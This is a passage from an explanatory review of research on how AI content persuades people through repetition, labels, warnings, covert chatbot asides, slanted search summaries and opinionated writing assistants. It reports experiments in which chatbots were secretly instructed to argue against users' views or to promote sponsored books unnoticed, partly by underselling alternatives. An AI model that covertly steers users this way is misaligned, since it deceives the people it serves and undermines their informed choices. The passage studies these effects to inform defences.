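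Mere exposure can influence people who scroll past a post, but only for some kinds of content. A logo or a candidate's face can become familiar through peripheral vision alone, whereas people have to take in the words of a claim, such as "polling places will close early", before they can believe it. Mere exposure might therefore help an AI-generated image of a politician more than an AI-written argument. Even so, liking a face slightly more because it is familiar is much less than changing a vote, which depends on many other things.

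The sleeper effect concerns people who paid close attention to a message. Normally a message becomes less persuasive as people forget it. But if they first discounted it because of its source, they may forget the source sooner than the argument, and the message then becomes more persuasive. In a 1951 demonstration, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles credited to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Right afterwards, the trustworthy sources had persuaded more students. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared.

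A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found a sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows over time, when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had made a strong first impression. The effect was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned after reading it that its source was doubtful. Ruth might meet those conditions if she watched the governor's clip twice, worried about it, and then heard from a friend that it was fake. Most people who saw it between two recipe videos would not. The sleeper effect is therefore more of a concern for the minority who are drawn in by an item they did not seek than for everyone who passes it.

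### Learning a fact and changing an opinion

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns facts. Kobayashi and colleagues tested what people had learned, and in most illusory truth experiments participants judge whether a statement is true. Opinions do not always change when beliefs about facts do. If two posts persuade Ruth that a basic income would lead some people to work less, she may still support it because she thinks the benefits outweigh that.

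*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) cites evidence that people find opinions truer when they are repeated, as they do moral judgments, product claims and health information. That evidence includes *That's just like, your opinion, man*, by Riesthuis and Woods, which applies the usual method to statements of opinion. But rating an opinion as truer minutes after reading it is a small step compared with changing one's position on a policy. When the covert chatbot argued against people's views on basic income for eight weeks, its small effect did not grow.

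Repetition may also make people feel better informed than they are. Dreston and Neubaum explain that several posts on one subject can make it familiar without adding information, and that people may mistake this familiarity for knowledge. In the survey, however, greater exposure went with feeling better informed only among people who sought out news, not among those who came across it by chance. Overconfidence from repetition may therefore be more of a problem for chosen exposure.

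### Whether AI makes repetition matter more

Language models can write a thousand versions of a claim for very little money. This will change more minds through repetition only if individual people see the claim more often as a result, and if the extra exposures continue to strengthen their belief.

AI makes text easier to produce, but it does not give people more time to read. A feed shows a limited number of posts, chosen by a ranking algorithm. If propagandists, advertisers and health agencies all publish ten times as much, each claim could get about the same share of a person's attention as before. AI-generated text helps a campaign most when its rivals do not use it, or when paraphrasing gets its posts past rules against duplicates. X, formerly Twitter, has said it would suppress duplicate posts, which is harder to do when every copy is worded differently.

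The first few repetitions of a claim also raise belief the most, and spaced repetitions work better than bunched ones, according to earlier findings summarized in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (2026). Suppose a second encounter adds 8 points of perceived truth and the next eight add 6 more in total. Showing a claim eight more times to 1,000 people who have already seen it twice would then add 6,000 points across the group. Using the same 8,000 encounters to show it a second time to 8,000 people who have seen it once would add 64,000. On this reasoning, a campaign with cheap text gains more by showing its claim a second time to people who have seen it once than by repeating it many times to the same people.

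Some researchers hope to test such questions by using language models to simulate social media users. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) showed that this is risky because results can vary widely between models. Four small models each saw a series of feeds in which one statement was repeated, then rated that statement and others they had not seen for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. One model rated the repeated statement as truer, as people do. Another rated it higher on every quality, which looks more like mere exposure. A third showed no change in truth ratings, and the fourth rated it as slightly truer but lower on other qualities.

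There are few experiments with people. In *Registered report*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed participants genuine photographs and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of some of the same images and some new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible whether or not AI had made them. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, the effect was stronger among people who were generally skeptical of the images. So repetition makes AI images more credible, but no more than it does for photographs. However, AI can make convincing pictures of events that never happened, which people may then see many times.

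Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested the inference about easily produced text most directly. They collected posts that people had copied word for word in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and the other about COVID-19. They then had an OpenAI model paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary much more varied and kept nearly all of the meaning. The 1,200 participants saw copied posts, paraphrased posts or unrelated control posts, so exposure was forced.

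Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief. Participants who read paraphrased posts rated the exact claim 0.13 points higher on a six-point scale than the control group did, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Copied posts had almost exactly zero effect. The 8-point average in TED equals at least 0.4 points on a six-point scale, so even the top of the interval is below the usual laboratory effect. Part of the reason may be that the claims were well known and politically divisive, and that participants' average belief in them was only about 2.5 out of 6. Paraphrased posts raised belief more among Republicans, who believed the claims more to begin with, than among Democrats, but this came from an unplanned analysis and was barely significant.

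Participants who read the paraphrased posts estimated slightly more public agreement with the campaigns' broad story than the control group did. Copied posts produced a smaller increase that was not statistically significant, and the difference between paraphrased and copied posts was not significant either. A reader could reasonably take twenty differently worded posts for the views of twenty people. If that impression later changed behavior, an experiment that measured only belief would miss the effect.

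Paraphrasing seems to avoid a drawback of repeating posts word for word. Participants who repeatedly saw the same wording were less willing than the control group to share one of the posts, while those who saw paraphrases were about as willing as the control group. The two groups that saw repeated or paraphrased posts were about equally likely to think that whoever wrote the posts was trying to convince them. Dash and colleagues had expected identical posts to make people suspect a coordinated attempt to persuade them, and paraphrases to hide the coordination.

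## Whether people resist less when they do not expect persuasion

People pay more attention to content they looked for, but they may resist content less when they come across it by chance. If a campaign worker knocks on Ruth's door, she knows the visitor wants to persuade her and can get ready to disagree, but she has no reason to do that when she overhears two strangers on a bus making the same case. She may be just as unguarded when she sees a post between two recipe videos, in which case it could persuade her more than an argument she went to find.

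Content people did not seek out could persuade them more than content they chose, because they do not expect persuasion and so resist it less. This requires that people argue back when they notice an attempt to persuade them, that unsought content hides the attempt, and that the drop in resistance matters more than the drop in attention. There is good evidence that people argue back. Whether unsought content hides its aim depends on the content, and attention usually matters more than resistance.

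### Overheard messages

In 1962, the psychologists Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether people are more easily persuaded by a conversation they think they are overhearing. They took Stanford students on a tour of a laboratory and had them practice "blind listening" to what seemed to be graduate students talking in another room. It was actually a six-minute recording in which the speakers called the link between smoking and lung cancer a misconception. Some students thought the speakers knew they were listening, and others thought they were eavesdropping. A week later, in class, the students filled in what looked like a government health survey. Those who thought they had been eavesdropping had moved further toward the speakers' view. The usual explanation, given in a Macmillan textbook, is that these students had no reason to suspect the speakers of altering what they said for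 an audience.

Both groups of students were listening on purpose, because that was the exercise. The experiment therefore shows how being a hidden audience affects people who are paying attention, but it can't show how people respond to a message they half hear while doing something else.

### Warnings and counter-arguing

In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term persuasion knowledge for what people learn about how others try to influence them. In their model, people who recognize a persuasion tactic become more skeptical or disengage, and may think less of whoever is using it. Psychologists had already studied the same idea by forewarning people that a message would try to change their minds.

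*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments on forewarning. In 17 studies, a warning made the message that followed 0.38 SD less persuasive. Seven studies also had a group that received neither warning nor message. Compared with that group, people who received both still moved 0.21 SD toward the message.

The effect of a warning depended heavily on whether people cared about the topic. Six experiments varied this, mostly by telling students that a new university policy, such as a comprehensive exam for seniors, would start either soon or in the distant future. Warnings cut persuasion by 0.92 SD when the outcome mattered to participants and by 0.01 SD when it didn't. Warnings also had no detectable effect in three experiments that gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message. This suggests that people resist by thinking of objections, which takes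 a motive and some time.

A message can move people away from its position if they are warned about it and think about the issue beforehand. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned students that an expert would argue against their view, then had them write down their thoughts before the message. According to Wood and Quinn, these students were about 0.74 SD further from the expert's position than students who received no warning and no message. Writing down their thoughts probably contributed to the difference, and few people do that before reading a post.

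Hiding a message's purpose therefore makes it more persuasive only if the audience would otherwise have argued with it. If Ruth has no interest in a zoning dispute and half watches a clip about it while cooking, she probably won't argue with it even if a banner identifies it as a campaign video. Hiding the purpose should matter more for someone who stops to watch because the dispute concerns her own street.

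### Reactance

People may also resist because they dislike pressure. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom of choice is threatened want to restore it, a response he called reactance. They can do so by rejecting what the message recommends. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011), from the University of Maryland, explains that reactance can make an advertisement or a public health campaign fail or even backfire. The two main remedies in earlier research are softer language and a closing line that leaves the choice to the audience.

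Reactance may make unsought messages less persuasive, because people may feel more pressure from a message they never asked for. That pressure probably depends on how easily they can avoid the message. Swiping past a video takes a moment, but someone working on a budget with a chatbot can't so easily avoid its opinion on basic income.

Reactance does not seem to explain most of the resistance in the forewarning experiments. If people were mainly defending their freedom, warnings that mention an intent to persuade should have had the largest effect. Wood and Quinn found similar reductions in persuasion for warnings that mentioned only the intent (0.45 SD), only the topic and position (0.42), or all three (0.39). They also note that few of the original studies measured what participants felt, so reactance is hard to confirm or rule out. Backfire seems uncommon. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues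 found no sign of it when people had to read partisan articles from the other side.

### "Made by AI" and "trying to persuade you"

In experiments with AI-written arguments, telling people that a message is meant to persuade them has made much more difference than labeling it as AI-written without stating its aim.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested AI-origin labels on 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages in favor of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. Each participant read one message, which was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points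 on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.1 points more than unlabeled messages (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 points less than messages with the human label. Neither difference was significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it. Older participants responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, but age was one of five characteristics that the researchers checked.

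Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of notice directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier experiment had produced relatively large shifts. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card identifying the chatbot as AI and a banner that stayed on screen during the conversation. A third saw the same card with extra information: the position the chatbot would argue for, the first part of its instructions, and the fact that those instructions told it not to reveal its goal.

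Average support rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. Disclosing the intent roughly halved the effect, and the estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies. This partial reduction is consistent with the older forewarning studies and with the book-shopping experiment, in which most people still picked a sponsored book despite a disclosure.

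Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the AI label failed because it gave people little new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked with a chatbot, and 29.5% of the group that saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. But this can't explain the result for written messages. Among readers who saw no label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% thought that AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. Most readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, and nearly all believed it, yet it did not change how much the message changed their views.

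A likelier explanation is that AI authorship is a weak reason to reject an argument that rests on evidence. If a message cites a study of drug prices, a reader can judge the point without knowing who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest something similar, and expect that labels might reduce persuasion more when messages are written to sound personal. Disclosing an intent to persuade gives readers a better reason for doubt, because someone who picks facts to win an argument will probably leave out the inconvenient ones.

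Participants' reports after the British conversations fit this account. Those given the intent disclosure said they argued back more in their heads than those given only the AI label, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, and found the conversation more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, and anger was close to the bottom of the scale in every group, which is more consistent with scrutiny than with reactance. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so some participants may have remembered arguing back because they had not changed their minds, rather than the reverse. Participants given the disclosure also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which may explain much of the disclosure's effect.

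All three groups knew that the chatbot was part of a campaign promoting the policy, so even the people given no notice had a hint of its aim. The experiment may therefore understate how much a persuader gains from complete concealment.

### A general warning

Disclosing persuasive intent requires someone to know the intent and report it honestly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short general warning that avoids this problem. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

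In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting position. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the shift in people's views by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, though the second estimate just missed statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. That warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the general warning's effect. People may not need to know a persuader's position to become more careful. The older forewarning studies showed the same pattern.

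Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The percentage is less certain than the interval suggests, because it depends on how far people would have shifted without a warning. People who first give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, whatever the chatbot argues. If this accounted for some of the shift in the group without a warning, the warnings removed more than 48% of the actual persuasion.

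The warning lowered trust in generative AI by less than a point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. That is encouraging, since a warning that put people off AI in general might also make them reject good information. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning made people better at telling accurate claims from misleading ones, and it could have reduced the influence of both.

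### Disliking the messenger

People can object to a chatbot and still find its arguments convincing. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them, then to read about a campaign from the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign meant to inform or persuade and whether a person or a chatbot would make contact.

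Contact that aimed to persuade raised people's sense of a threat to their freedom by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, while using a chatbot raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. Each made the contact about half a point less acceptable to people in both countries. Using a chatbot also led more people to agree that campaigns should not operate this way than aiming to persuade did. People seem to experience open persuasion as pressure and to regard a chatbot canvasser as improper.

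Describing the contact as AI-run had no detectable effect on willingness to take part in either country, but it made people more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in the United Kingdom. Participants reacted to a description, not an actual conversation. In the British chatbot experiment, the AI label did not make people judge the campaign more harshly. This may be because everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to AI, whereas the descriptions compared a chatbot with a human canvasser.

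### Hidden aims in sought and unsought content

People can often see the purpose of content they didn't seek, such as advertisements in their feeds and posts from accounts with party slogans in their names. The claim that unsought content catches people off guard assumes that they can't. People also seek out content whose purpose they can't see.

| | Aim is easy to see | Aim is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
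| Unsought | An advertisement for a candidate in a feed | The fake clip of the governor |
| Sought | A chatbot on a candidate's website | A slanted answer from a general-purpose chatbot |

When Ruth asks a chatbot about the ballot measure, she probably expects information, not advocacy. She also reads the answer closely because she has to vote. If the answer is slanted, she pays attention without resisting, which is the best combination for a persuader. Walster and Festinger's experiment is closer to this case than to scrolling a feed, since the students listened carefully to people they did not suspect of trying to persuade them.

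Hiding persuasion isn't enough to make it effective, either. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the covert chatbot changed attitudes far less than a single open conversation did, though the amount of persuasion people received also differed.

### Lower resistance against lower attention

Suppose, in favor of the argument, that people are always on guard with content they seek and never with content they come across. Let *E* be the effect of a message on someone who reads it off guard, and *k* the fraction of that effect left when the reader is on guard. If a share *u* of people read the unsought version and a share *s* read the sought version, the average effects are

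unsought: *u* × *E*

sought: *s* × *k* × *E*.

The unsought message has the larger average effect only if *u* / *s* is greater than *k*. In the British experiment *k* was about one half (6.3 points against 13). For the older forewarning studies the estimate is lower, at roughly 36%, because people moved by 0.21 SD with a warning and would have moved by about 0.59 SD (0.21 + 0.38) without one. The 0.21 and 0.38 come from different sets of studies, so the 36% is only a rough guide.

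If 90% of people who open an article read it, then between 32% and 45% of those who come across it in a feed would have to read it for the unsought version to have the larger average effect. If only 10% did, matching the 100 in 1,000 who watched the governor's clip through in the earlier example, the unsought version would have between a fifth and a third of the average effect of the sought one. These shares are invented, but the unsought version has a much smaller average effect unless about a third or more of the people who come across it read it.

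An alarming and realistic video could hold far more people's attention than a written argument, and if half the people shown it watched it, unsought exposure would have the larger effect. Among people who read or watch an item to the end, hiding its aim makes it more persuasive, potentially doubling its effect or more.

### Labels and warnings in a feed

None of these experiments on labels or warnings had participants scroll through a feed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made participants keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and they caution that their results don't show whether labels are useful in feeds, where people may not know what produced a post.

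AI-origin labels could matter more in a feed than they did in these experiments. People who are not thinking hard about a message tend to rely on simple rules, such as "people generally agree with people they like" (Chaiken, 1980). If people scrolling a feed apply a similar rule to AI content, the label might lead them to reject a message whose evidence would have persuaded a careful reader.

The label also gives people more reason to doubt a video than a written argument. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, but the governor's clip is convincing only because it looks like a recording of a real event. A viewer who learns that AI made the clip loses the main reason to believe that polling places will close early. The null results for labels on written arguments are therefore weak evidence about labels on fabricated videos.

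Disclosures of persuasive intent will probably have less effect in a feed, because people scrolling are often distracted or indifferent, and warnings had little effect in experiments that created those conditions. Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, conclude that warnings work best without distraction and can backfire if they stress how gullible people are. In the pooled experiments, people who expected a persuasive message on a subject of little importance to them often shifted toward its position before it arrived, but the shift disappeared when the researchers canceled the message. Wood and Quinn interpret the shift as a way to avoid feeling easily persuaded later.

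Timing is another problem. Wood and Quinn included only experiments in which the message came within 15 minutes of the warning, and Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before a single conversation. A general warning would be the easiest of these notices to use with a feed, because nobody has to identify the author or purpose of each post. But it would have to work on posts that people see days later. Repeating the warning might not solve this, because people may stop noticing one they see every day.

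## AI content inserted into tasks people chose

Unrequested AI content inserted into a task, such as the chatbot's remark in Ruth's household budget, gets attention that most posts in a feed don't, because the person is already concentrating on the task.

That attention helps a persuader only if it extends to the persuasive content. In experiments so far, a chatbot's passing remarks on a side issue have changed opinions very little, while AI text about the question a person was working on has changed them more. In most of these experiments, researchers assigned both the task and the content, so the exposure was forced. The main exception is the eight-week experiment on basic income, in which participants used the chatbot for whatever they liked.

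### Eight weeks of asides

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Those insertions were easy to spot, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the effects of subtler persuasion by a chatbot.

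Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 active users to a covert group, whose chatbot argued against their view of basic income, and 1,106 to an ordinary chatbot. Another 632 had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert chatbot's hidden instruction limited it to a sentence or two on basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had turned to something like jobs, money or taxes. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

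The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have a firm view on it and it fits easily into everyday conversation. On their platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

The covert arguments produced a shift of 0.034 SD, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points, for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be close to nothing or twice as large as the estimate. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The covert arguments shifted the "vote" by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

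This tenfold gap is between an aside and an assigned argument, not between incidental and chosen exposure. The researchers put the open conversation into a paid survey and picked its subject, and no group in the experiment sought out either the aside or the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot about basic income out of curiosity might be more open to the answer, or might know more and be harder to persuade.

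### Why the asides did so little

The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once. Velez and colleagues calculate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

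Directly comparing people who encountered the subject with people who didn't would introduce self-selection bias. The researchers instead divided the effect on the whole group (0.034 SD) by the instruction's effect on the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side (an increase of 51 percentage points). This gives an effect of 0.068 SD, calculated before rounding, among people who heard the arguments, which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The estimate is valid if the instruction changed attitudes only through those conversations.

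Time explains some of what remains. Participants answered questions about basic income right after the open conversation, whereas the last aside might have been weeks earlier. The effect was larger among people who had recently had a conversation with an opening for the subject:

| Last opening before the final survey | Effect on everyone in the covert group (SD) | Estimated effect on those reached (SD) |
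|---|---|---|
| Any time, or none (all respondents) | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |

The researchers did not plan this analysis, and they warn against treating the figures as causal because participants' own behavior determined which row they fell into. People with an opening on the last day may simply have been heavier users. Taken at face value, the figures attribute a factor of about two in the tenfold gap to limited reach, another factor of two to fading, and the remaining factor of two and a half to something else.

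That remainder probably reflects the weakness of the asides. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. The arguments against basic income were also gentler, often granting its benefits before expressing doubt. The covert effect was 0.022 SD on supporters, who heard those arguments, and 0.057 SD on opponents, who heard the case in favor.

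Hearing more asides did not change people's attitudes more. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is not much repetition, so this is weak evidence about a chatbot that returns to a subject every day.

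Neither the models nor the secrecy explains the small effect. In a separate test with 1,000 people, single assigned conversations with the platform's two models moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. In a pilot during the first weeks on the platform, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. Covert persuasion therefore worked when the conversation was about the subject it was meant to influence.

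### Suspicion

Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group was 0.13 SD more likely to say that the platform was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. The open conversation produced much larger differences, of 1.55 and 1.28 SD. But the covert group was also about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it.

They did not actually use it less or trust it less during the eight weeks. The usage figure should not reassure a company with a hidden agenda much, because participants were paid for their conversations and ordinary customers can leave. Suspicion can also weaken a chatbot's later arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans had a short assigned conversation with ChatGPT about an economic policy. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who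 had first read that its training data leaned toward the other party's sources.

Velez and colleagues say their estimate could be too high for ordinary use because minds are easy to change on basic income, and because the payments and suggested questions created extra openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on polarized issues. They say the estimate could also be too low, because their instruction to the model was deliberately restrained, participants knew they might encounter persuasion, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because it was so small that the researchers canceled a planned follow-up survey.

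The largest gap in the evidence concerns slanted answers. A chatbot can make an aside only when the conversation allows one, but a company could instead slant the answers to questions people ask. Search summaries are the best-studied case.

### Summaries above search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health subjects: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Four of the five groups also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o wrote to mention only the benefits or only the harms. It appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page. The fifth group saw the same results without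 a summary.

Summaries of the benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale (0.25 SD), and summaries of the harms lowered them by 0.40 points (0.27 SD). Summaries of the harms also made people less inclined to consume the product and moved their policy views by 0.23 SD. Summaries of the benefits had no significant effect on either outcome, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant.

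The summaries contained nothing beyond the results below them, so everyone had access to the same information. People also spent about as long on the page with or without a summary. The summaries probably changed attitudes by selecting which results to repeat, since a hurried reader who sees four of twelve results in a summary would assume those four matter most.

A harm summary lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top than in the middle. Combined with the average effect, that implies a drop of about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For benefit summaries, the advantage of the top position was smaller and not significant. Position did not detectably affect intentions or policy views.

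These effects are several times larger than the 0.068 SD for people whom the chatbot's asides reached. One reason is that the whole page was about raw milk, whereas a remark on basic income interrupts a conversation about something else. Another is that the researchers told participants to look at the page and gave them nothing else to do. Participants also answered the questions a moment later. The closest comparison from the basic income experiment is the 24-hour estimate of 0.14 SD, a little over half the effect of a summary. Timing may therefore account for much of the difference, but Xu and colleagues asked about attitudes only once, so their experiment can't show how quickly the effect would have faded.

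Xu and colleagues point out that their participants passively viewed a static page whose links did not work. This forced exposure differs from a real search in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Someone who searches for advice about ibuprofen cares about the answer and reads it closely, but can also open a hospital's website or search again. The summaries in the experiment were also one-sided by design, so the results show what a slanted summary could do, not what Google's summaries usually do.

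But Ruth probably won't open the hospital's website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, who clicked on a source cited in the AI summary in about 1% of visits. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when none did. That comparison alone doesn't show that summaries discourage clicking, since Google may tend to show them for simple questions that need no further reading.

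Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how AI summaries affect clicks in a field experiment on 1,065 people. For two weeks, a browser extension silently removed the summaries for some of them and left Google unchanged for others. Summaries appeared, or would have appeared, for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it did not, a reduction of 38%. The reduction was concentrated in searches with the summary at the top of the page. People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches. Agarwal and Sen studied clicks and satisfaction, not beliefs, but their result means that people who see a misleading summary visit fewer other sources.

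The links in an AI summary may reassure people more than they inform them. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results raised people's trust in the results, even when the references were wrong or invented.

Slanted search answers can affect political views too, at least on unfamiliar subjects. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned people to AI search results favoring or opposing ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected participants' views of the system, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were swayed less, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that summaries of benefits worked best on people who knew little about the subject. People who trusted AI more were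 swayed more in the health experiment but less in the voting one, so trust in AI is not yet a reliable guide to who is vulnerable.

### Steering a choice

Commercial steering goes further than a slanted summary because the AI system advises people on the decision they are making. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular e-book readers shop for books using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored. The researchers varied how hard the system pushed the sponsored books, then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favored.

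| How participants shopped | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

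(Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, and counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

Putting sponsored books first and replacing the search page with a chatbot each had little effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade caused the large increase. The warning and labels lowered the figure by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

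The chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by underselling the others. It added caveats to books without a sponsor far more often than to sponsored ones and gave many of them flat, brief descriptions, but it rarely made things up. Conversations in which it undersold the others more were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the underselling themselves, so readers who were easier to persuade might also have prompted more of it. The finding fits the search experiment, where a summary changed attitudes by leaving things out.

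Here too, telling the chatbot to hide its aim reduced its advantage over the search page, roughly halving it from 39 points to 18. That is still a large effect, and only 15% of people in that group reported noticing any bias. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment had a much smaller effect, probably because it could make its case only in passing, while the shopping chatbot was doing the job people had asked it to do.

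The same technique is unlikely to shift votes by 39 points. Participants were choosing a free book and mostly had no stake in which one they got. Most people already have some view on a political question, and that is harder to change than a choice between books they haven't read. Few participants gave up their book after disclosure, though. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group.

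### Suggestions while writing

Writing assistants suggest words to people while they are working out what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant, which the researchers had set up to favor one side, that suggested the next words whenever they paused.

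People whose writing assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in its favor, and an assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the writing, 35% of unaided writers said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for it. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD.

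Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted about 12% whole from the assistant. People who finished quickly wrote posts closer to the assistant's view, but so did people who took four to six minutes. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

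In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI writing assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished thinking of their own points. The writers then switched from searching their memory to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, and built on it if they did. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could edit the text.

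The logs show only an association, because writers' own words influenced what the assistant suggested next. But this account would explain why people don't resist the assistant's influence. Writers check whether a suggestion fits the sentence and seems reasonable, and a suggestion can pass that check even if the assistant has left out the other side. And someone who has just written an argument in favor of social media may take it as evidence of their own opinion.

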